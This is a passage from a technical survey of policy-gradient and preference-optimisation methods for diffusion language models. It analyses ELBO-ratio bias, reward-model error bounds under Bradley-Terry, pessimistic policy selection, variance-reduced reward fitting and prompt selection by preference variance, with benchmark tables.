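| BGPO, 1 | 43.5 | 83.5 |
| BGPO, 2 | 44.1 | 82.5 |
| BGPO, 4 | 44.1 | 83.0 |
| BGPO, 8 | 45.3 | 83.9 |
| BGPO, 16 | 45.7 | 84.3 |
| Online VRPO, 4 | 44.1 | 83.3 |

One copy gives nearly two-thirds of the gain on MATH500 and more than four-fifths of the gain on GSM8K. With four copies, BGPO and online VRPO perform about equally well, so BGPO's advantage comes from the additional copies rather than the bound. Lin and colleagues tested every 20 steps and reported the best checkpoint, which makes all the scores somewhat optimistic.

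Another BGPO experiment computed the gradient of one batch eight times for each number of copies tested and compared the results with a gradient from 256 copies. Both the spread and the reported bias fell as the number of copies grew. But these measurements were taken in on-policy training, where the BGPO gradient is unbiased for any number of copies. The measured bias is probably random error that remains after averaging eight noisy gradients.

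Extra copies add relatively little to the running time of policy-gradient training because generation takes up most of it. Ou and colleagues needed 5.6 hours for 100 steps with one sample per estimate and 9.1 hours with four. In DPO, the running time grows almost in proportion to the number of copies.

### Upper and lower bounds together

None of these methods corrects the ELBO gap, and the exponential turns changes in the gap into a factor on the ratio. *GenPO++* (2026), which deals with generative policies for control tasks, gives the exact relation:

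ELBO ratio = true ratio · exp( gap under the old policy − gap under the new policy ).

If the gap on an answer shrinks from 4.0 to 3.8, the ELBO ratio is 22% too high. That error is enough to trigger a clip at 1.2 even if the answer's likelihood hasn't changed.

Wang, Rashidinejad and colleagues (2025), in *SPG*, address the gap and drop the ratio at the same time. Their objective is the average of A · log π_θ(y | x), without an exponential. For good answers they raise the ELBO, which guarantees a minimum for the likelihood. Lowering the ELBO of a bad answer guarantees nothing, since the likelihood lies above it, so for bad answers they lower an upper bound. Apart from a constant, this bound is

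(1/b) · Σ_i log E{ (1/t) · 1(token i masked) · p(y_i | y_t)^b }, with b ≥ 1,

where 1(·) is 1 if token i is masked and 0 otherwise. With exact averages, the two halves together give a lower bound on the intended objective.

Here the logarithm is outside the average, so sampling brings back a Jensen bias. If the quantity inside is 0.9 or 0.1 with equal probability, the correct value is log 0.5 = −0.69, but the logarithm of a single draw averages −1.20. The estimate is therefore too low on average and may no longer be an upper bound. Wang and colleagues found that an unbiased but looser bound worked worse. For bad answers they used a weighted mixture of the upper bound and the ELBO. They proved that each parameter has a single mixing weight that minimises its gradient variance, but this weight can differ between parameters, and training uses one weight for all of them.

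The SPG paper reports gains over earlier methods of up to 3.6 points on GSM8K, 2.6 on MATH500, 18.4 on Countdown and 27.0 on Sudoku. These gains are not due to the bounds alone, because SPG also masks answers block by block to match the way LLaDA generates them.

### Direct comparisons and later work

Liu and colleagues compared several methods on MATH. Diffu-GRPO reached 32.8%, which was no better than the untrained model. GRPO with three ELBO samples reached 34.2%, and SPG reached 36.1%. Their own method, STP, reached 36.2%, and 36.6% when combined with SPG. STP keeps 5% of an answer's tokens fixed and skips the last generation steps. According to their proof, only the fixed tokens lower the variance, roughly in proportion to their share. But skipping steps alone gave 36.6% and fixing tokens alone gave 35.2%, so most of the improvement seems to come from something other than this reduction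 in variance.

Comparisons between papers are less reliable. ESPO reaches 84.7% on Sudoku and BGPO reaches 26.9%, both starting from the same model and generating 256 tokens. This difference is far too large to attribute to the estimator without a common training set-up.

Later work has not settled how serious the remaining bias is. *GDSD* (2026) notes that four samples are often enough for effective training, but that the bias of ELBO-based methods can lead to collapse. *LLaDA2.1* (2026) attributes the small scale of earlier experiments to high variance and the computation required, and reports much larger training runs that compute ELBOs block by block in parallel.

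### Checkable rewards and human preferences

The experiments with GDPO, SPG, BGPO, ESPO and STP all used tasks with checkable answers, such as mathematics, code and puzzles. LLaDA 1.5 learned from preference pairs, but through DPO rather than a policy-gradient method. Zhu and colleagues did not test their proposed extension to PPO and GRPO.

The errors in the ratio don't depend on the source of the reward, because V is determined by the model, the answer and the random draws. The results on inflation, clipping and length normalisation therefore carry over to rewards based on human preferences, but the benchmark gains may not. A program can check a Sudoku solution without error, whereas a reward model fitted to human comparisons makes mistakes, and these enter the advantage A however precisely the ratio is estimated. Training on a narrow reward can also weaken other abilities. After training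 on mathematics with BGPO, LLaDA's HumanEval score fell from 45.1 to 44.2 and its MBPP score from 39.1 to 38.6.

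## Reward models fitted to a limited number of comparisons

In the cases so far, preference scores were noisy because training estimated likelihoods from random samples. A reward model, the separate network that predicts human preferences, computes its score exactly in one pass. The score still has error because developers fit the model to a finite set of human judgements, and a different set would have produced a different model. Developers can reduce this error by collecting more comparisons, but not by using more computation. *Statistical and Algorithmic Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2025) points out that large, reliable sets of comparisons take a lot of time and money to collect.

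### The estimation bound

*Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons* (Zhu, Jordan and Jiao, 2023) bounds the error for a linear reward model. A fixed network turns each prompt and answer into a vector φ of d numbers, called features, and the reward is their weighted sum, r = θ·φ. Only the weights θ need fitting. For language models, φ usually comes from the pretrained network with its last layer removed.

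People compare N pairs of answers. Let x_i be the difference between the features of the two answers in pair i. The preference score is then s_i = θ·x_i, and under the Bradley-Terry model people choose the first answer with probability σ(s_i). Developers choose the estimate θ̂ that minimises the average log-sigmoid loss over the N comparisons. With probability at least 1 − δ,

‖θ̂ − θ*‖_M ≤ C · √( (d + log(1/δ)) / (γ²N) ), where γ = 1 / (2 + e^R + e^(−R)).

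The symbols have these meanings:

- θ* is the vector of true weights, which the theorem assumes to exist.
- R is the largest score, in absolute value, that any permitted weights can give to any pair.
- M is the matrix (1/N) · Σ x_i x_iᵀ, and ‖Δ‖_M = √(ΔᵀMΔ) is the root mean square of Δ·x_i. The left side is therefore the typical error of the score over the compared pairs.
- C is a constant that does not depend on the data, and the paper gives no value for it.

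This form requires comparisons that cover all d directions of the feature space. Otherwise the bound has a further term.

If the features have length at most L and the weights have length at most B, then R = 2LB. The lemma states LB, but its proof uses 2LB, and the difference matters because R appears in an exponent. With LB = 5, the printed formula gives a γ of 0.0066, but the proof supports only 0.000045.

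### Why γ appears

The proof compares the curvature of the loss with the randomness of its gradient. The second derivative of the average loss is

(1/N) · Σ σ(s_i) σ(−s_i) x_i x_iᵀ.

The factor σ(s)σ(−s) is 1/4 at s = 0 and falls to γ at s = ±R. Write Δ = θ̂ − θ*. At θ̂, the loss therefore lies at least (γ/2)‖Δ‖²_M above its tangent at θ*. But θ̂ has the lowest loss of all, so the tangent must drop by at least that much on the way:

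(γ/2) · ‖Δ‖²_M ≤ −∇loss(θ*) · Δ.

With unlimited data, the gradient at θ* would be zero. With N comparisons it is −(1/N) · Σ e_i x_i, where e_i is the outcome of comparison i (1 or 0) minus its probability. Each e_i has mean zero and a variance of at most 1/4. By the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality, the right side is at most g · ‖Δ‖_M, where g² = ∇ᵀM⁻¹∇ has a mean of at most d/(4N). Dividing by ‖Δ‖_M and squaring gives

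E‖Δ‖²_M ≤ (4/γ²) · d/(4N) = d / (γ²N).

The constant for the mean squared error is thus 1. Zhu, Jordan and Jiao use a concentration inequality instead of the average, which gives a bound that holds with probability 1 − δ.

The derivation gives a looser bound than necessary because it combines the largest possible variance of e_i, 1/4, with the smallest possible curvature, γ, although both the variance and the curvature equal σ(s_i)σ(−s_i). A pair with a nearly certain outcome contributes little curvature but also little noise. Standard large-sample theory accounts for this and bounds the mean squared error by d/(γN), so the number of comparisons needed grows like e^R rather than e^(2R).

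The table uses 4,096 features and 350,000 comparisons, the number of pairs in LLaDA 1.5. An upset is a judgement in favour of the worse answer.

| R | γ | Upsets at a score of R | √(d/(γ²N)) | √(d/(γN)) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.197 | 1 in 3.7 | 0.55 | 0.24 |
| 5 | 0.0066 | 1 in 149 | 16 | 1.3 |
| 10 | 0.000045 | 1 in 22,000 | 2,400 | 16 |

The true and estimated scores both lie between −R and R, so no error can exceed 2R. At R = 5 that limit is 10, so the value of 16 is uninformative. Even the large-sample figure is unreliable at R = 10, because if every pair had a score of 10, the data set would contain about 16 upsets, far too few to determine 4,096 weights.

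The bound is also weaker when developers train the whole network. The reward is then no longer linear in the parameters, and the bound gains a term that does not shrink as N grows. Zhu, Jordan and Jiao leave open whether anyone can remove this term.

### Flat losses tolerate noise but teach little

The error bound for reward models depends on the log-sigmoid's smallest curvature, γ, which limits how precisely comparisons can determine the score. The bound in LLaDA 1.5 instead uses the largest curvature, 1/4, because it limits how much a noisy score can distort the loss.

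Both constants describe the same trade-off. The loss is nearly flat for clear-cut pairs, so noise on them is almost harmless, but minimising the loss also does almost nothing to correct a wrong score on them. If the estimated score is one unit too low, the expected loss rises by 0.12 when the true score is 0, but by only 0.00003 when the true score is 10. In 1,000 comparisons of two answers whose true score is 10, the chance that even one judgement favours the worse answer is about 4%. Usually all the judgements agree, and the data then fit a score of 20 slightly better than a score of 10.

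### Must the error grow exponentially?

Zhu, Jordan and Jiao also prove a lower bound of order √(d/N) on the reward that any method must lose, and conclude that their method is optimal up to constant factors. But the difficult cases in that proof have weights of length at most 1, so R is small and γ counts as a constant. The proof therefore does not establish that the exponential factor is necessary.

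It is necessary if two very unequal answers are compared only with each other. N comparisons of a pair determine its score s with a variance of about 1 / (N · σ(s)σ(−s)), which is 22,000/N for a score of 10. Intermediate answers make the task much easier. Suppose three answers lie between the two, so that each neighbouring pair has a score of 2.5. Splitting the N comparisons equally over the four steps and adding the four estimated scores gives a variance of 228/N, about a hundredth of the direct figure. In general, steps of size s give

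variance ≈ R² / { N · s² · σ(s)σ(−s) }.

Under the Bradley-Terry model, when two answers whose scores differ by R are compared directly, the variance of the estimated difference grows exponentially with R. If they are instead compared through a chain of intermediate answers spaced s apart in score, the variance grows with the square of R. For a fixed total number of comparisons, divided equally among the adjacent pairs, the variance is smallest at s ≈ 2.4, where people choose the better answer of each pair about 92% of the time.

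The calculation assumes that suitable intermediate answers exist, that developers can choose which pairs people judge, and that scores add up along the chain, as the Bradley-Terry model implies. Developers can choose the pairs in what *Statistical and Algorithmic Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* calls online training, where new comparisons arrive as the model learns, but not with a fixed data set. In a linear reward model, the shared weights can replace the chain even with fixed data. Pairs with moderate scores determine the weights, which the model then uses to score extreme pairs, but this works only if the moderate pairs cover the same feature directions.

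Zhu, Jordan and Jiao suggest choosing new comparisons whose feature differences the earlier ones cover least. This rule ignores the curvature of the loss, so it can select pairs whose outcome is already predictable. Weighting each pair by σ(s)σ(−s), where s is the difference between the two responses' scores, would correct this but requires a rough estimate of s beforehand.

Rankings also collect more information from each annotator. InstructGPT, an early OpenAI model trained on human preferences, used rankings of K answers, each split into K(K − 1)/2 pairs. Zhu, Jordan and Jiao prove that fitting to these pairs still converges to the right weights as N grows, but that fitting each ranking as a whole gives a lower variance in large samples.

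### From the reward error to the policy

A small score error over the compared pairs doesn't guarantee a good policy. Training favors answers with high estimated reward, and these may be kinds of answers that were hardly ever compared, so their estimates may be less accurate.

The paper constructs a case with a single prompt and four possible answers, whose true rewards are −0.9, −1, 0 and 0.1. Their features are (1, 1, 0), (1, 0, 0), (0, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0), so answers 1 and 2 share a feature that answers 3 and 4 lack. People compare answers 2 and 3 once, and answers 1 and 2 in every other comparison. The comparison of answers 2 and 3 is the only evidence about the shared feature. People prefer answer 2 in it with probability 0.27, although answer 3 is better. If they do, the fitted model gives the feature a large positive weight, and a policy that maximises the estimated reward picks answer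 1 instead of answer 4. The expected loss of reward remains about 0.27 however many times people compare answers 1 and 2. The theorem gives a lower bound of 0.1 on the loss.

The estimation bound still holds here. A wrong weight on the shared feature affects one comparison in N, so it hardly changes the root mean square error over all of them.

Zhu, Jordan and Jiao therefore use pessimism: they rank policies by a lower confidence limit on the reward instead of the estimate itself. Let φ_π be the average features of a policy's answers, let v be a reference vector such as the most common features in the data, and let f be the error bound for the weights. The pessimistic value is

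θ̂ · (φ_π − v) − f · √{ (φ_π − v)ᵀ M⁻¹ (φ_π − v) }.

The square root is large when the comparisons provide little information about how the policy's answers differ from v. The next table shows the formula's values for the four answers when the single comparison is wrong, with N = 10,000, f = 3/√N = 0.03 and v = 0.

| Answer | True reward | Estimated reward | Penalty | Pessimistic value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
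| 1 | −0.9 | 1.46 | 3.00 | −1.54 |
| 2 | −1.0 | 1.36 | 3.00 | −1.64 |
| 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 0.1 | 0.10 | 0.03 | 0.07 |

Pessimism selects answer 4. The penalty on answer 4 shrinks as N grows, while the penalties on answers 1 and 2 stay at 3 because only one comparison gives information about the feature they share.

The guarantee for the policy follows in a few steps. If the true weights lie within the error bound, no policy's pessimistic value exceeds its true value. The chosen policy is therefore at least as good as its own pessimistic value, which is at least that of the best policy. The best policy's pessimistic value falls short of its true value by at most twice its penalty. So the reward lost is at most

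2f · √{ (φ_best − v)ᵀ M⁻¹ (φ_best − v) }.

When a policy is chosen pessimistically, by maximising a lower confidence bound on its reward, the comparisons need to cover only the best policy's answers. Without pessimism, the error bound also depends on the uncertainty about the chosen policy's reward, and maximisation favours policies whose reward the model overestimates.

The theoretical f contains the factor 1/γ, which at R = 10 would make the penalty so large that almost any departure from v would look harmful. Anyone applying the method would therefore have to tune f by experiment. The formula may not be directly usable for neural networks. Zhu, Jordan and Jiao regard the usual KL penalty as a practical form of pessimism, but it is crude because it depends only on how far the policy moves from the reference model, not on whether people have compared the answers it moves towards.

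### When the preference model is wrong

The bounds assume that true weights exist, but real preferences may not fit any Bradley-Terry model. People can prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, or change their judgement with the context. Inattention also violates the model's assumptions. If annotators choose at random 5% of the time and two answers' true scores differ by 10, the difference estimated from direct comparisons converges to 3.7. The estimate from the four-step chain converges to 8.9, so intermediate answers also reduce this error.

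Ye, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback for Large Language Models Fine-Tuning*, keep the simple reward model and try to fit it more precisely. Their method, variance-reduced preference optimisation (VRPO), is called Robust-RLHF VRPO here to distinguish it from the unrelated VRPO method of LLaDA 1.5. It addresses the variance that comes from which answers people happened to compare.

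The method first trains an auxiliary preference model, which is more flexible than the reward model and need not assign rewards at all. It then fits the reward model to the average over all comparisons of

ℓ(y_1, y_2, z) − ℓ_aux(y_1, y_2) + E_ref{ ℓ_aux(y_1′, y_2′) }.

Here ℓ is the ordinary loss with the human label z, and ℓ_aux is the loss averaged over both possible labels, weighted by the auxiliary model's probabilities. E_ref averages over new pairs of answers that the reference model generates for the same prompt. These pairs require computation but no human labelling. If the original answers also came from the reference model, the two auxiliary terms cancel on average, so the full loss has the same expected value as ℓ.

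The variance of the fitted weights depends on the variance of the loss gradient for one comparison. That variance comes from the randomness of human labels, the choice of answers for a given prompt, and the choice of prompts. A perfect auxiliary model removes the part due to the choice of answers.

Suppose that two kinds of answer pair are equally common for one prompt, and a reward model with a single feature cannot distinguish them. People prefer the first answer 90% of the time in one kind and 50% in the other. The best Bradley-Terry fit is 70% for both. The gradient then has a variance of 0.21, of which 0.17 is label noise and 0.04 comes from the difference between the two kinds. Removing the 0.04 has the same effect as collecting about 24% more comparisons. An auxiliary model that mistakes each kind for the other would raise the variance to 0.33.

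If the Bradley-Terry model is correct, the average gradient at the true weights is zero for every pair, so the choice of answers adds no variance to remove. Consistent with this, Ye and colleagues prove that their method lowers the variance and mean squared error of the weights when the reward or preference model is misspecified, and makes no difference in large samples when both are correct. In the correct case, the method still has an advantage, because its estimate converges to the true weights if either the auxiliary model or the assumed reference model is right.

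Lower variance does not correct a misspecified reward model, because the fitted weights still approach the same imperfect limit, with less scatter. Ye and colleagues also prove that the resulting policy loses less reward, but this result requires more than lower variance. Random errors in the weights around an imperfect limit can sometimes improve the true reward, so reducing them helps only under additional conditions on the shape of the true reward.

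In experiments on Anthropic's Helpful and Harmless data, a collection of human comparisons, the method's answers won between 53% and 98% of comparisons against nine baselines. A 53% win rate is close to a tie. Win rates near 98% are hard to explain by lower variance alone, because the method does not reduce label noise, so other differences between the methods probably contributed.

### Choosing prompts by preference variance

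Developers can also save comparisons by labelling only the most useful prompts. Guo, Li and colleagues (2025), in *On the Role of Preference Variance in Preference Optimization*, propose a criterion for DPO. For a prompt x, draw two answers independently from the policy and let p be the model's probability that the first is preferred. The preference variance is

PVar(x) = Var(p), with p = σ( r(x, y_1) − r(x, y_2) ).

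By symmetry, p has a mean of one half, so PVar lies between 0 and 0.25. Answers to a question such as "Are you an AI assistant?" are similar, so PVar is near 0. A request for help with hacking may produce both refusals and instructions, which would make PVar much higher. PVar is 0.116 if half of the answers have a reward 4 units above the rest, and 0.005 if the difference is 0.4 units.

The main theorem bounds the length of the DPO gradient for one prompt:

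‖∇loss(x)‖ ≤ 8β · T · J · PVar(x)^(1/3),

where T is the maximum answer length in tokens and J limits how fast the network's outputs change with its parameters. The proof separates pairs with p within a distance c of one half from the rest. By Chebyshev's inequality, the rest make up at most PVar/c² of all pairs. This gives a bound of 4βTJ · (c + PVar/c²), and the best choice of c leads to the cube root.

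A shorter argument gives a stronger result. Swapping the two answers reverses the sign of the difference between their gradients, so a constant weight of one half contributes nothing on average. Only p − ½ matters, and the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality gives

‖∇loss(x)‖ ≤ 4β · T · J · √PVar(x).

This is smaller than the published bound for every possible value of PVar.

Both versions have a more serious problem, because the proof treats the preferred and rejected answers as independent draws from the policy and so ignores the labels. At the start of training, every implicit reward is 0, so PVar is 0 and the theorem would imply a zero gradient. But every labelled pair then has a weight of one half, and training starts to change the policy.

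Including the labels repairs the argument. If people prefer the first answer with probability p*, the average gradient for a pair is proportional to p − p*, and

‖∇loss(x)‖ ≤ 4β · T · J · √( E(p − p*)² ).

At the start of training, p is one half, so the average under the root is the preference variance of the human judgements. This supports choosing prompts by that variance before training. Later, the gradient depends on how much the model and people disagree, so it vanishes once the policy has learned a prompt's preferences, even if the preference variance is high.

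### The error from an outside reward model

Human preference probabilities are unknown before labelling, so Guo and colleagues estimate PVar with an existing reward model and five answers from the starting policy. Their second theorem replaces PVar by this estimate plus an error term:

2 · sup|r_θ − r_out| + 2 · sup|r_out − r*| + 6 · TV.

The suprema are worst cases over all answers, comparing the policy's implicit reward r_θ with the outside reward r_out, and r_out with the true reward r*. TV is the total variation distance between the answer pairs that the current policy and the starting policy generate. The proof gives 4 times the error of the outside model, rather than the 2 times stated in the theorem. The theorem still holds, because one can compare r_θ with r_out directly, without using r*.

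The error term is too large for the bound to be useful. PVar never exceeds 0.25, and a disagreement of 0.125 on a single answer adds 0.25 to the error term. At the start of training, r_θ is 0 for every answer, while an outside reward model's scores may well differ by several units. Guo and colleagues acknowledge that their approach assumes the error terms don't dominate, and they take their good results as a sign that this assumption holds. But the results could equally be good even though the bound is uninformative. With the repaired inequality, the error is only the root mean square difference between the outside model's preference probabilities and the human ones, which can be small even if a few rewards are far off.

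An upper bound also supports only half of the selection rule. It shows that prompts with low preference variance produce small gradients, but experiments are needed to show that prompts with high variance produce large or useful ones.

### Results of selecting prompts

Guo and colleagues trained two language models separately on the half of the prompts with the highest PVar, a random half, and the half with the lowest. The table gives the win rates in per cent, in that order. AlpacaEval tests how well models follow general instructions and, like Arena-Hard, uses a GPT-4 judge. The AlpacaEval scores in the table are corrected for answer length.

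| Model and prompts | AlpacaEval 2.0 | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, UltraFeedback | 36.2, 34.9, 34.8 | 32.2, 31.0, 30.7 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, Chatbot Arena | 36.2, 33.6, 32.9 | 30.0, 28.8, 29.2 |
| Mistral 7B, UltraFeedback | 31.2, 31.0, 30.1 | 19.6, 17.7, 18.8 |
| Mistral 7B, Chatbot Arena | 32.5, 29.1, 28.2 | 20.4, 18.0, 16.7 |

High-variance prompts beat random ones by an average of 1.9 points on AlpacaEval and 1.7 on Arena-Hard. The standard errors are 1 to 2 points, so most of the individual differences could be due to chance, but all eight favor high-variance prompts. The same reward model selected the prompts and chose the preferred and rejected answers, so high-variance prompts necessarily had clearer winners. Cleaner labels may therefore explain part of the gain.

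In another experiment, Guo and colleagues selected prompts with reward models of 8, 3 and 1 billion parameters and compared PVar with the reward gap, the largest reward difference between any two answers. PVar gave higher win rates in all six comparisons. On the Helpful and Harmless data, its length-corrected advantage was 0.4, 2.1 and 1.1 points as the reward model became smaller. These figures don't support their claim that the advantage grows with the least reliable model.

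PVar's advantage over the reward gap fits the theory of reward estimation. Comparisons determine large reward differences poorly, and the reward gap depends directly on those differences. PVar passes each difference through the sigmoid, which is nearly flat at large values. If a reward model gives a difference of 15 where 10 is correct, the reward gap is 50% too large, but PVar barely changes.

The experiment most relevant to scarce comparisons used UltraFeedback's original labels, which the paper describes as human annotations. Training on the 10% of prompts with the highest PVar raised Llama's length-corrected win rate from 24.8% to 34.3%, compared with 32.5% for training on all prompts. On Arena-Hard, the selected prompts gave 30.3% and the full set 28.8%. These differences are again about the size of the errors, but matching the full data set with a tenth of the labels is still useful.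 However, Guo and colleagues report no run on a random tenth. If most of the benefit comes from the first few thousand pairs, a random selection might have done nearly as well.

### High preference variance and low score variance

Reducing the score variance V, as LLaDA 1.5 does, is compatible with favouring high preference variance (PVar). V is only noise in the estimates for one fixed pair of answers, while PVar compares different pairs and reflects real differences in quality between the answers.

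Noise can make PVar look larger than it is. If all answers to a prompt are equally good, every exact score is 0 and so is PVar. But if the estimated scores are +1 or −1 with equal probability, the estimated preference probabilities are 0.73 and 0.27, and their variance is 0.053. Using noisy ELBO-based scores to select prompts could therefore favor those with the noisiest estimates over those with the most informative answers. Guo and colleagues did not have this problem because their reward models gave exact scores. For a masked diffusion model, a lower V would make the selection more reliable. Two independent estimates of each score would also help, as they do in removing the bias of a squared loss. Each estimate gives a preference probability, and the product of the two probabilities' deviations from one half, averaged over the scores, has an expected value of 0 for the prompt with equally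 good answers.
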